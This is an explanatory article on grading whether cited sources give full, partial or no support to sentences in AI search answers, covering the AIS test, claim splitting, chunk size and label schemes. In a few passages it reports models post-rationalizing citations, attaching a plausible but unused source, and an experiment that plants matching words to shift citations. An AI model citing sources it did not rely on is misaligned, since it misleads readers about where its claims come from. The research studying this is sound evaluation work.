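# Grading whether citations support AI-generated claims: full, partial and no support

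## What a support judgment is and where the three grades come from

A generative search engine retrieves web pages and writes a prose answer with in-line citations to them, usually small numbered links beside the sentences. The citations let readers check the answer. To test whether the cited pages support the answer, researchers go through it one statement at a time, where a statement is usually a single sentence. A trained human grader compares the statement with a source it cites and decides how much of it the source supports. This decision is called a support judgment, and it has three possible grades: full support if the source backs everything in the statement, partial support if it backs only some of it, and no support if it backs none of it.

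*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) illustrates the three grades with an answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. One sentence in the answer begins "Webb has captured the first direct image of an exoplanet" and then adds "the Pillars of Creation in the Eagle Nebula". Its first citation is to a NASA page on which researchers confirm an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star, with Webb's help. Confirming a planet is different from photographing it, and the page doesn't support the claim about the nebula either, so the grade is no support. The second citation is to a CNN page with Webb's new picture of the Pillars of Creation. This page supports only half the sentence, so the grade is partial support. For full support, a single page would have to back both halves. The next sentence in the answer makes only one claim, that the telescope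 will study the next object to pass through from interstellar space, and it gets full support from a NASA page about that plan.

Such faults were common in 2023, when Liu and colleagues found full support for only 51.5% of the sentences in answers from four commercial engines. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites a more recent count by Xu and colleagues, who still found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. The two figures use different units and methods.

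### Where the citations in an answer come from

In a guide for website owners, Google says its AI Overviews and AI Mode use retrieval-augmented generation. The search system fetches pages from its index, and a model uses their content to write a response with links to supporting pages. The model also issues related queries. For example, if a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, it may also search for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Google also says that its models identify more supporting pages while they generate the response. A linked page may therefore not be the source of the wording.

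Systems differ in when they attach a citation to a sentence. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements. The model may write the citation along with the sentence, select passages first and write only from those, or finish the text and leave a separate module to find sources for it. According to the paper, Perplexity and ChatGPT's search work in the first way and Claude's search in the second.

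When a model writes citations as it generates an answer, the citations are generated text too. OpenAI's developer guide *Citation Formatting* describes a system in which each retrieved source has an identifier. The prompt instructs the model to write that identifier, between special markers, after the text the source supports, and software later turns the markers into links. The prompt also asks for sources that directly support the text, but the sample code checks only that a marker is well formed and does not compare the sentence with the source. For each citation, OpenAI's web search tool provides the page's address and title, and the start and end positions of the cited text in the answer. The marker and these details can all be correct even when the page does not support the sentence.

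Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model asked to name the capital of Germany answers Berlin and cites two documents, one that identifies Berlin as the capital and one about the city's nightlife. The second document is real and on topic, but it doesn't support the answer. Wallat and colleagues suspect that in such cases the model already has the answer from its training and then finds a document to cite through a shallow method such as matching words. They call this post-rationalization.

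Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a model would cite a passage because it shared words with the answer. They had a small open model answer questions from five retrieved passages, copied four consecutive words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ran the question again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among the passages. On one set of questions with Wikipedia passages, the citation moved to the altered passage in 52 of 371 cases, about one in seven. On a set with passages from the wider web, it moved in only 25 of 864. Because the model was small and the matching words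 were planted, these rates are a poor guide to how often commercial engines go wrong, but they do make word-matching a credible explanation for citations like the one to Berlin's night-life.

Post-rationalization is a different fault from missing support. A model may produce an answer without relying on a source, then attach a page that happens to fully support it. Wallat and colleagues call such a citation correct but unfaithful. A grader who has only the sentence and the page cannot tell it from a faithful one. Support judgments are about correctness in this sense, not how the model arrived at its sentence.

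### Verifiability and truth

The grades measure verifiability, which means that a reader can confirm each statement from the sources cited for it. Liu and colleagues took the word from Wikipedia, where it names a core content policy. As worded in April 2024, the policy requires that other people be able to check that information comes from a reliable source. Material that someone has challenged, or is likely to challenge, needs an in-line citation to a source that "directly supports" it, which means that the information is explicitly present in the source. An editor who looks up a reference and does not find the information has in effect made a support judgment, and may tag the passage as having failed verification or remove it.

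An earlier version of the policy set the threshold for inclusion at "verifiability, not truth". Some readers concluded that Wikipedia was indifferent to truth, though the Wikipedia essay *Verifiable but not false* rejects that reading. Still, a citation can support a false sentence or fail to support a true one. Liu and colleagues' instructions to their graders include the sample sentences "The moon landing was staged" and "The sky is blue". A web page by someone who believes in the hoax would fully support the first sentence. The second has no support if its only citation leads to a page about something else.

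Liu and colleagues measure support rather than truth because the truth of all but the simplest claims is difficult to judge, whereas a reader with a good citation can look at the source and decide how far to trust it. Search companies also rely on readers to check. Google warns in its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that the overviews will make mistakes, and tells users to click the supporting links and check elsewhere. This works only for people who click, and Liu and colleagues concede that many may not bother when a response sounds helpful and confident.

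### The "according to the source" test

Liu and colleagues adopted a rule called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) for deciding when a source backs a statement. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues devised it at Google and described it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). They intended it for text that a model generates from a known source, including summaries and descriptions of tables. In the rule's simplest form, a statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

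Many sentences do not fit into that frame as they stand. Suppose that a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, asks how old he was when it came out, and gets the reply "he was 25 years old". Out of context nobody can check that. Rashkin and colleagues therefore put in its place a paraphrase with the same meaning that stands on its own, for which they use the linguists' term explicature: George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out. They write *E*(*c*, *s*) for the paraphrase of *s* in its context *c*, which consists of the preceding conversation and the time. The full definition then has four conditions:

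1. The system provides, along with *s*, a set of parts *P* of some body of text or data.
2. A reader can interpret *s* in the context *c*.
3. *E*(*c*, *s*) is a declarative sentence that needs no context beyond the time. (A question fails here.)
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *E*(*c*, *s*)".

If the source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968, the reply passes. The paragraph doesn't give his age as 25, so the hearer has to work it out by subtraction. How much such inference to allow depends on the hearer and the chosen level of confidence. Rashkin and colleagues admit that the generic hearer is an idealization. Real annotators bring different background knowledge to the same pair of texts.

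The test gives a yes or a no. In the experiments of Rashkin and colleagues, annotators first read the model's output without the source and decided whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and judged whether it fully supported all of the information in the output. Anything less counted as a no. If a reply gives the New York subway's opening date as "late 1904" and the document gives only the year, the answer is no, even if the subway did open late that year. The answer is also no if a reply lists six basketball players as having won four All-Star MVP awards each, when the document lists four awards for two of the players and three for the others. A reply unrelated to its document also gets a no. Rashkin and colleagues chose the yes-or-no form to keep the task simple, and they acknowledged that some uses would need finer measures.

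They also told annotators to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and left that to a separate evaluation. On this point the researchers' notion is narrower than Wikipedia's, which requires a reliable source. Every sentence of an answer can therefore pass the test even if all the cited pages are unreliable.

### Why single citations have a middle grade

Liu and colleagues kept the test unchanged for the statement as a whole. The grader takes all the pages that a statement cites together and judges, yes or no, whether a generic hearer, given the query and the rest of the answer, would affirm the statement according to those pages. This joint judgment fits their idea of verifiability, which requires full support for every statement, because a reader who can confirm only half of a sentence still has to take the other half on trust.

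A yes-or-no question is harder to apply to single citations. Liu and colleagues discuss a sentence that says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with a citation after each benefit. The first page supports only the cardiovascular benefit and the second only the cholesterol benefit. If a grader asked whether each page alone supports the whole sentence, both would fail, although together they support it completely. Liu and colleagues offer no general argument for having three grades. They use this example in a footnote about scoring to explain that systems should not lose credit for combining information from several sources.

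The joint judgment alone cannot show which pages contribute support. If a third, irrelevant citation were added to the cycling sentence, the joint judgment would still be yes and each page would still get a no on its own, so the judgments would not distinguish the two useful pages from the irrelevant one. With a middle grade, the two useful pages get partial and the irrelevant one gets none.

The grades for individual citations don't determine the joint judgment either. When two pages each partially support a statement, the joint judgment is yes if they cover different halves of it and no if they cover the same half. Graders therefore make the joint judgment separately whenever a statement has more than one citation. With only one citation they don't need to, because full support means yes and partial or no support means no.

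Two older tasks also use three labels, which are easily confused with the three support grades. Textual entailment, also known as natural language inference, asks whether one text follows from another, and its usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Automated fact checking uses supported, refuted and not enough information. The third label in each set means that the evidence neither establishes the claim nor rules it out, not that it supports part of the claim. The difference shows when people apply both schemes to the same examples.

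| Statement | Content of the source | Support grade | Entailment label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison was 25 when the album came out | His date of birth and the month of release | Full | Entailment |
| The subway opened in late 1904 | It opened in 1904 | Partial | Neutral |
| Six players have won four awards each | Two have won four, the others three | Partial | Contradiction |
| The capital of Germany is Berlin | Berlin's night-life | None | Neutral |

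Researchers often check citations with entailment models, as Wallat and colleagues note. These classifiers are trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and they usually label each pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. None of these labels corresponds to partial support, which is spread over two of them. The neutral label covers both irrelevant pages and pages that back nearly the whole sentence.

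## Preparing an answer for grading

How researchers divide up an answer before grading affects the share of partial grades. They also have to decide which statements each citation covers, which statements need a citation, and how much of the source the grader sees. Different decisions can give very different results for the same answer and sources.

### Sentences or smaller claims

Liu and colleagues knew that one sentence can make several claims, but they had their graders judge whole sentences. Their example is "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", with one citation after "glass" and another after "plastic". Each cited page may support only the half it is cited for and so get a partial grade, even though both citations are correctly placed. Splitting the sentence into "Cups can be made of glass" and "Cups can be made of plastic", each with its own citation, would raise both grades to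 full.

Liu and colleagues divided answers into sentences rather than claims because linguistics has no clear definition of a claim. Sentences are easy to find, and another team that repeats the work will get nearly the same list.

Several later teams split sentences anyway. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's generative search engine, Reddit Answers, breaks each response into "atomic claims", the smallest propositions that make sense on their own. It does this because a grade for a whole sentence does not show which part has support. Splitting can also expose an error among correct statements. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026) about a gene variant's effects on nerve cells, the source supports two parts of a claim and contradicts the third. An entailment model labeled the whole claim as supported, and detected the contradiction only when given the parts one at a time.

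It is hard to know when to stop splitting a sentence without a definition of a claim. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) gives the practical rule of splitting a conjunction when its parts could get different labels. This rule splits the sentence about cups. Splitting claims this finely makes a middle grade less necessary, and *EvoTrustRAG* doesn't have one. But a claim with no conjunction to split can still be partly supported. For example, a source that gives only the year 1904 supports part of the claim that the subway opened in late 1904.

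A fragment may also make no sense on its own, like the reply "he was 25 years old" in the example about George Harrison. Splitting produces more such fragments, so *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) pairs it with a rewriting step that restores each one's missing context. If the rewriting makes a mistake, the grader judges a different claim from the one in the answer.

Each piece also needs the right citation. If both claims about cups inherited both citations, a grader would mark the page on plastic as no support for the claim about glass, and vice versa. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a study of answers that cite moments in recordings, annotators matched citations to individual facts by hand. A model had drafted the list of facts, but splitting still took an average of 36 seconds per sentence, plus 48 seconds to settle disagreements.

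Grading by sentence takes less work, but it puts systems that write long sentences at a disadvantage. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen language models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach word-for-word quotes to their claims. An automatic judge then compared each sentence with its quotes. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the quotes fully supported 59.3% of sentences under 25 words, but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share fell less, from 81.0% to 72.1%, and the model wrote fewer long sentences. With GPT-5.4's mix of sentence lengths, Claude Opus 5 would have scored about 45% overall instead of 37.8%. GPT-5.4 scored 76.9%, so sentence length explains only a small part of the gap.

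### Which statements a citation covers

Liu and colleagues assigned to each sentence the citations that appear inside it. If a sentence lists three fruits with a citation after each and a fourth citation at the end, graders compare all four cited pages with the whole sentence. A sentence without citations gets none from the sentences around it. But writers often put one citation after a whole passage, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that a citation after two statements could apply to both or only to the second.

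Human editors have the same trouble. Wikipedia's *Why most sentences should be cited*, an essay by an editor, criticizes paragraphs with a single reference at the end. To learn which sentences the reference covers, a reader has to search the edit history to find who added each one, and then trust that this person took everything from the source. A reader can't do this with a generated answer, because it has no edit history.

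Zhang and colleagues made the choice adjustable by having each citation cover up to a chosen number of the claim-making sentences before it, but none from before the previous citation. Suppose an answer has two such sentences followed by a citation, then three more followed by another. If each citation covers one sentence, only the second and fifth sentences have a source, but if each covers up to three, all five do.

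For twelve of the fourteen models, raising the limit from one sentence to five increased the share of sentences with a citation by at most four percentage points. But for GPT-4.1 mini, which tended to gather its citations at the end of the answer, the share rose from 49.6% to 86.3%. The one-sentence limit penalizes that model for where it places its citations, but the five-sentence limit counts citations that may have nothing to do with the earlier sentences. Graders can only find out whether they do by judging whether the citations support those sentences.

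The organizers of a research competition can avoid the problem by setting the answer format. Participants in the TREC 2024 RAG Track had to submit answers already divided into sentences, each with its own list of citations (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*). Auditors of commercial engines have to work with what the engine displays, unless they can get data such as the start and end positions that OpenAI's web search tool records for cited text.

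### Which statements need a citation

Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the external world needs a citation, even "The sky is blue" or "The Pope is Catholic", because a generated statement may be wrong and what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. The rule also covers statements that nobody could realistically document, such as the sample claim in their instructions that the basketball player LeBron James took 261,960 breaths in February 2023.

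Before judging support, graders removed questions, commands, hypothetical scenarios and statements the speaker makes about itself, such as "As a language model, I do not have the ability to ban books." Sentences that already had a citation stayed in automatically.

In an essay begun in 2007 and reprinted in The Signpost's *Yes, the sky is blue* (2022), Wikipedia editors argue against citing the obvious. They accept that articles need reliable sources but say that many editors misunderstand the policy, which lets uncontroversial statements go without an in-line citation. Liu and colleagues' rule is stricter and marks an answer down for missing citations that few readers would mind, such as one for a closing sentence that only repeats points cited earlier. The rule also has a loophole for claims phrased as beliefs. "The moon landing was staged" needs a citation, but "I believe that the moon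 landing was staged" does not, because it reports the speaker's belief.

Still, the broad rule suits generated answers better. Wikipedia can be lenient because any later reader may challenge a sentence and ask for a source, while an answer from a search engine may have only one reader. Under a narrower rule, graders would also have to guess what that reader might doubt, and their guesses would differ. The drawback of the broad rule is that many of the omissions that lower a score can be harmless.

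Automatic filters can also exclude much of a model's output from grading. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to keep only sentences that state a checkable clinical claim. For most of the fourteen models, the filter kept more than 95% of the sentences, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 it kept only 345 of 792, so that model's scores cover less than half of what it wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5 often put quotes from the guidelines directly into its answers, and many sentences had little content of their own once the software had removed the citation markers.

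### How much of the source the grader sees

Liu and colleagues had graders open the cited web page. When graders chose full or partial support, they also copied out the fewest sentences that justified the grade. Opening the page shows graders what a reader would see by clicking the link, but a long page takes time to search.

At TREC, the competition that Thakur and colleagues describe, judges read short passages instead. The organizers had cut about 11 million web documents into overlapping passages of ten sentences, most of them 500 to 1,000 characters long. This was fair to the participants because their systems cited passages and the judges could read the whole passage. A commercial engine usually links to a page, so a grader who sees only one passage from it may miss evidence elsewhere on the page.

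A cruder shortcut is to keep only the beginning of each text. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that this inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. A citation gets marked as unsupported when the evidence for it was in the part that was cut. They give no exact figure, but an error of that size could easily hide the differences between two systems.

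For their smaller judge models, Goo and colleagues moved a 600-character window through the text in steps of 300 characters and accepted a citation if any window supported the statement. This method finds support anywhere in the text if it fits in one window, but can miss support spread across sentences that are far apart.

Zhang and colleagues showed their judge even less, only the quotes that a model had attached. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of all its claims. In one case the model advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote included the aspirin recommendation but not the twelfth-week start.

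When a second automatic check looked for such missing details in all the guideline sections that the model had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. The lower figure measures how often a reader could confirm a claim from the quotes on the screen. The higher figure overstates how well the citations support the claims, because it also counts claims whose evidence was in a section that the model had read but not cited for them.

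### Dead links, paywalls and changed pages

Sometimes the grader cannot see the source. Liu and colleagues provided a separate answer, "Article Not Accessible", for dead links and paywalls. Researchers then have to decide whether to count such a citation as a failure. A study of verifiability has good reason to count it, because a reader who can't open the page can't confirm the statement. But the page may contain the evidence, and the engine may have read text behind the paywall, so a study of how accurately engines report their sources should leave these cases out. If researchers publish the number of inaccessible pages separately, others can calculate the result either way.

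Changed pages are harder to notice because the link still works. Liu and colleagues collected their answers in February and March 2023. A grader who opens a cited link later sees the current version of the page, and its owner may have since added the missing fact or deleted the supporting one. Saving a copy of the page when the engine answers solves this problem and lets a second grader judge the same text. TREC's fixed collection of passages has the same advantage. But a saved copy does not show whether someone who follows the link today can still confirm the statement.

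### How finely the system cites

The amount of text to check also depends on whether the system cites a page, a paragraph or a single sentence. Many developers and benchmark designers prefer single sentences because a reader can check them quickly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested how well models perform when citing single sentences in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026).

Researchers gave four open models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, 585 questions along with complete documents that contained the evidence. Software divided each document into numbered chunks, and the models cited chunks by number. Between runs, the researchers changed only the chunk size, from one sentence to 32, so the models received the same text each time.

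Larger chunks usually mean more cited text, which could itself improve support. Wang and colleagues therefore grouped the statements by the total number of sentences cited and compared chunk sizes only within each group. For example, a statement that cites eight separate sentences is in the same group as one that cites a single eight-sentence chunk.

An automatic judge gave each statement two scores. One was the share of its cited chunks that contained any relevant information. The other was a grade for all its chunks together: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. The researchers combined the two in a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either score is low. The combined scores for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters were:

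| Sentences cited per statement | Smallest chunk size compared | Score | Best chunk size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 | 0.506 | 2 | 0.588 |
| 4–7 | 1 | 0.507 | 4 | 0.687 |
| 8–15 | 1 | 0.372 | 8 | 0.667 |
| 16–31 | 2 | 0.398 | 4 | 0.677 |
| 32–63 | 4 | 0.495 | 32 | 0.688 |

The questions came from only four datasets, and the confidence intervals overlap in every row, but the direction was consistent. Wang and colleagues compared sixteen combinations of model and amount of cited text, leaving out the group with two or three cited sentences. The smallest chunks never scored best, and chunks of four or eight sentences scored best in twelve combinations. The best size beat the smallest by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. Moving from single sentences to each model's best chunk size changed correctness only slightly, by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

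Wang and colleagues suggest that a single sentence often lacks the context it needs to serve as evidence. In their example, a model correctly answers a question about a man called Alberic III and cites the sentence that names him, but the relationship in question appears in nearby sentences. A chunk of several sentences would have included it.

The scoring also favors large chunks. A chunk of sixteen sentences counts as relevant if even one of them is, while a model that cites the same sixteen sentences separately loses credit for the other fifteen. Wang and colleagues reply that the grade for all the chunks together does not depend on how the software cuts the text, and that this grade usually fell at the largest sizes. Their reply explains why very large chunks do worse but does not explain why very small ones do. In seven of the sixteen combinations, this grade was highest at the smallest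 size, so the better combined score for larger chunks came from the relevance measure.

The groups may also contain different kinds of statements. With single-sentence chunks, Llama 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences for only 339 statements, probably the more complicated ones. With eight-sentence chunks, a single citation put a statement in that group, which then contained 1,077 statements. Another test avoids this problem by scoring all statements together. The researchers chose the best chunk size for each dataset using half of the questions, then applied it to the other half. Scores rose by 16% to 30% over single-sentence citation, although part of the gain still came from the lenient relevance measure.

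Chunk size can reverse the ranking of models. Among statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked last of the four with two-sentence chunks but first with sixteen-sentence chunks, while Llama 8B dropped from second to last. If an audit compares an engine that cites sentences with one that cites pages, its results may therefore reflect the citation format as well as citation quality.

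Wang and colleagues graded 200 statements themselves to test the automatic judge. Their impression was that they often had to read beyond the citation to judge a claim when chunks were one or two sentences long, while with chunks of sixteen or more sentences, most of the work was finding the relevant part. They did not measure how quickly people can check citations of different lengths.

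## Choosing between full, partial and no support

Liu and colleagues gave their graders written guidelines that split each judgment into two questions. The grader first works out what information the statement provides, using the user's query and the rest of the response but ignoring the citations. The grader then checks whether the statement is true according to the cited page. A grader who started with the page could easily read its contents into a vague statement.

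Some statements make no sense without their context. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks whether it is wrong to exaggerate in a letter of recommendation, and the response begins "Yes, it is wrong." The grader has to read this as the claim that exaggerating in such letters is wrong, and look for that claim on the cited page. Another response says 32 characters travel to Canterbury in Chaucer's *The Canterbury Tales*, then adds that "this includes" the narrator, the host and the Canon's yeoman. The guidelines replace "this" with the 32 characters, so the number becomes part of the second sentence too. If the cited page has a different number, the same mistake keeps both sentences from being graded as fully supported.

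For the second question, the grader applies the "according to the source" test. If the support is full or partial, the grader then copies the evidence into a box, which can stay blank when the support comes from an image or from the article as a whole.

*Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a statement that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies in the Southern Ocean off the coast of Tasmania. The cited page confirms the humidity but not the location, so the human grader chose partial support. The evidence to copy would be the sentence about humidity. If the page had also located the island, the grade would be full support, and the evidence would include the sentence giving the location. If the page were about Tasmanian beaches and never mentioned the island, the grade would be no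 support, and there would be no evidence to copy.

A page might locate the island correctly but list another place as the most humid. It would then support half of the statement and contradict the other half. Published definitions of the grades differ on how to grade such a page.

### Where the definitions differ

In their paper, Liu and colleagues define partial support to include statements whose other parts are "missing or contradictory", so the page about the island gets a partial grade. But their graders' guidelines mention only missing parts. The graders also had six options. Besides the three grades and "Article Not Accessible", they could answer that the statement was too unclear to judge, or that the citation "has support but also refutes" the statement.

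A grader could reasonably have chosen this last option for the page about the island. It also fits a page that presents evidence on both sides of a single claim. The joint judgment had a similar extra answer for citations that contradict each other. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues list only the three grades in their table of the resulting data, with 6,616 full, 1,445 partial and 4,620 none. These totals don't show how many of the partial grades involve a contradiction.

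Thakur and colleagues used another version at TREC. They defined no support as a passage that is "completely irrelevant" and backs no part of the sentence. A passage that contradicts the whole sentence is highly relevant, so strictly it fits none of the grades, although most judges would presumably choose no support. The prompt for their automatic judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, omits the word "irrelevant" and limits partial support to cases where the passage leaves out part of the sentence. The human and automatic judges therefore worked from slightly different definitions. At TREC, "no support" also covers sentences without a citation.

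In *MedCite* (2025), a study of cited medical answers, partial support can also mean that the article is closely related to the statement, even if it backs no identifiable part of it. When a statement uses a term that the article never mentions, the guidelines recommend partial or no support, "depending on how closely related the information is". Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, an article that is only closely related to the statement provides no support.

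### Statements that go further than the source

Even with a fixed definition, a single wrong number can be hard to grade. For *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected answers from New Bing, then Microsoft's generative search engine. One answer gives Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31%, up 1.17% from 2019. The cited page gives 3.81%, up 0.67%. The answer has the correct country, year and direction of change, but the wrong rate, which is what the user asked for.

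By Liu and colleagues' definition, this statement gets partial support because the page confirms that unemployment rose. If the answer had given only the incorrect 4.31% figure, the grade would have been no support, so adding a vague but true claim raised the grade.

Yue and colleagues also treat small differences as contradictions. One answer gives the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as $131,930, according to the job site Indeed, while the cited page gives $132,147. The two exact figures conflict, although a reader would hardly care about the $217 difference and the page would fully support "about $132,000". The engine may even have copied the figure correctly, since Indeed's running estimate may have changed before anyone checked.

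Words such as "reportedly" and "may" are easier to overlook than numbers. One answer to a TREC query about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships states as fact that one of them inspired her song "Dear John". The cited passage makes the same connection but adds that Swift refuses to confirm it. The human judge and GPT-4o both chose full support. This is defensible because the passage states the connection outright, but readers of the answer aren't told of the doubt. Liu and colleagues let graders mark a citation as both supporting and refuting a statement, which would have recorded the doubt.

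The decision is simpler when the source is hedged throughout. If a page says only that two people "reportedly dated", then "According to the page, they dated" is inaccurate, and the unhedged claim "They dated" deserves partial support at most. A page that establishes a fact also supports a more cautious version of it.

An answer may also generalize from a single case. Another TREC sentence describes Swift's inexperience as a factor in her relationships, "with some partners reportedly taking advantage of her naivety". The passage discusses only one partner. The human judge chose full support and GPT-4o chose partial, and Thakur and colleagues sided with the human. Partial seems the better grade by their own definition, because the passage doesn't support the claim about more than one partner. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), which proposes labels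 for legal answers, has an explicit rule that a source gives partial support if it supports only a narrower proposition. For example, a general rule on filing deadlines may cover ordinary civil cases but not the exception for federal agencies.

In *MedCite*, a citation "may qualify" as partial support in the opposite case, when the article discusses a class of treatments and the statement names one treatment in that class. This is sensible if the article describes what is typical of the class, because a particular treatment may be an exception. But if the article makes a claim about every treatment in the class, the statement follows from it, and partial support is too harsh a grade.

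Summary sentences generalize even more. The Swift answer in Thakur and colleagues' paper ends by calling her age "crucial" to the dynamics and outcomes of her relationships, and cites two passages. One is about a single relationship that lasted from October to December 2010. It can support a small part of the summary, but the grade would probably be no support even if both passages were judged together. Any evidence for such a sentence is spread across all the sources in the answer, and "crucial" may be the model's own conclusion.

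A source does not partially support a statement just because both cover the same topic. In an example from Yue and colleagues, an answer gives the highest average price of gasoline in the United States in 2022 as $6.34 a gallon, in California. The excerpt from the cited news article gives a national average of $4.865 and reports prices above $5 in ten states. It covers the same subject and period but confirms neither the figure nor the state, so the grade is no support.

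Graders can also be too strict. One TREC sentence describes Swift as becoming "less naive and more discerning" as she matured. A source quoted in the passage calls her "way less naive", but nothing in the passage matches "more discerning". The human judge chose no support, although the passage supports half of the description.

### Gaps that the grader has to fill

Few sources word a claim exactly as the answer does. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared sentences from Wikipedia with the web pages they cite, after splitting each sentence into smaller claims. Of 127 such claims, taken from 50 sentences with full or partial support, 52.8% required the reader to infer something about the situation, while 26.0% were direct paraphrases. Inference is probably less common in ordinary text, because the researchers had already removed sentences that were easy for an entailment model.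 Still, a rule against inference would lower many grades.

How much a grader may infer from a source is less clear. One Wikipedia sentence describes a mixed martial arts title fight between two women as a rematch. The cited article announces the fight and mentions that both took part in a televised competition the year before. A generous grader might infer that they fought each other there, while a strict one would object that they could have taken part without meeting.

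Support is less open to doubt when the claim follows from the source by arithmetic. For example, a source that reports COVID-19 in over 189 countries supports a claim that it was in more than 185. But *MedCite* requires the citation to support every key term explicitly. A grader who took this literally could refuse full support for the statement of George Harrison's age because the source gives only dates. The proposal for legal answers avoids this problem by labeling "inferential support" separately from direct support.

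Pronouns and other references can make support hard to judge, whether they appear in the source or the answer. In an example from Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, the statement is that some people believe athletes should be allowed to take performance-enhancing drugs. In the cited passage, the writer argues that child athletes should be allowed "the same drugs" as others, without naming the drugs. The human grader chose full support. Someone reading that passage would have to guess which drugs the writer meant unless they could check the rest of the page.

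Other gaps require outside knowledge. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a claim that United defeated Arsenal 5–4, where the source describes a 5–4 victory by the "Busby Babes", a nickname for Manchester United's team of the 1950s. Here the grader uses outside knowledge to understand the source, which is different from using it to supply a missing fact. In one TREC case, a human judge graded a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles as fully supported, although the passage never mentions him. Thakur and colleagues suspect that judges who make such mistakes rely on what they already know about the topic.

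Statements that something has not happened need particular care. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a tool for checking legal answers, calls them an edge case because there may be no page to cite. Sometimes there is one, as in an example from Yue and colleagues where an answer states that Rockstar Games has not officially announced a release date for its game GTA 6. The cited article estimates a date but notes that there is no official confirmation, so it supports the answer. An article that never mentioned an announcement would not support it, because the writer might have left the announcement out or not known about it.

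### Labels for the type of error

Yue and colleagues proposed labels for the type of error instead of the degree of support. A statement is *attributable* if the reference fully supports it, *extrapolatory* if the reference lacks the information to confirm it, and *contradictory* if the two conflict. They argue that these labels help users understand what went wrong and help developers correct it. A system that adds unsupported details may need different training from one that miscopies numbers.

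Unlike the middle grade, this scheme separates the wrong unemployment rate from the missing location of Macquarie Island. But the extrapolatory label, like the neutral label in textual entailment, covers very different cases. One answer was that people in the early 1800s believed ketchup could treat indigestion, jaundice and diarrhea. The excerpt from its source describes a doctor who recommended a tomato blend for all three and published recipes for ketchup pills, but it doesn't include a date. Yue and colleagues label the answer extrapolatory. They give the same label to a claim about the apostle Paul's "thorn in his side" that cites an article about thorn, a letter of the Old English alphabet. Under the three grades, the ketchup answer would get partial support and the claim about Paul would get no support.

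The scheme also has no label that fits a mixture of support and contradiction well. Yue and colleagues concede that complex cases can blur the boundaries between their labels, but they consider such cases very rare. To train automatic judges, they reused a collection of health claims rated by human fact checkers and relabeled the "mixture" claims as extrapolatory. If "mixture" means that a claim is partly true and partly false, the new label doesn't show that part of the claim is false.

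Their printed guidelines swap the definitions of extrapolatory and contradictory, although the examples below them are correct. The mistake probably did little harm because the researchers labeled the search engine answers themselves, but another team that copied the definitions could reverse the two labels.

Later researchers have both split and merged these labels. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) uses four: supportive, insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant. These would put the ketchup source and the article about the letter in different classes. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) combines contradictory and extrapolatory into a single "not attributable" class, which brings back the yes-or-no test.

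### Grades built from smaller claims

Kamoi and colleagues kept three grades but had people assign them only to the smaller claims within each sentence. A rule then graded the sentence as supported if all its claims were supported, not supported if none had any support, and partially supported otherwise. Graders also highlighted the unsupported words in each claim. If they highlighted every word, the claim counted as not supported.

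The rule changes the proportions of the grades considerably. These are the shares in the part of the data that the researchers set aside for development:

| Unit | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Smaller claim | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

Sentences contained three claims on average, and a sentence missed the full grade if even one claim was unsupported. The 54.7% does not describe Wikipedia as a whole, because the researchers left out sentences that had only one claim or were easy for their model. It does show how many partial grades can come from combining claims rather than from claims that are hard to judge.

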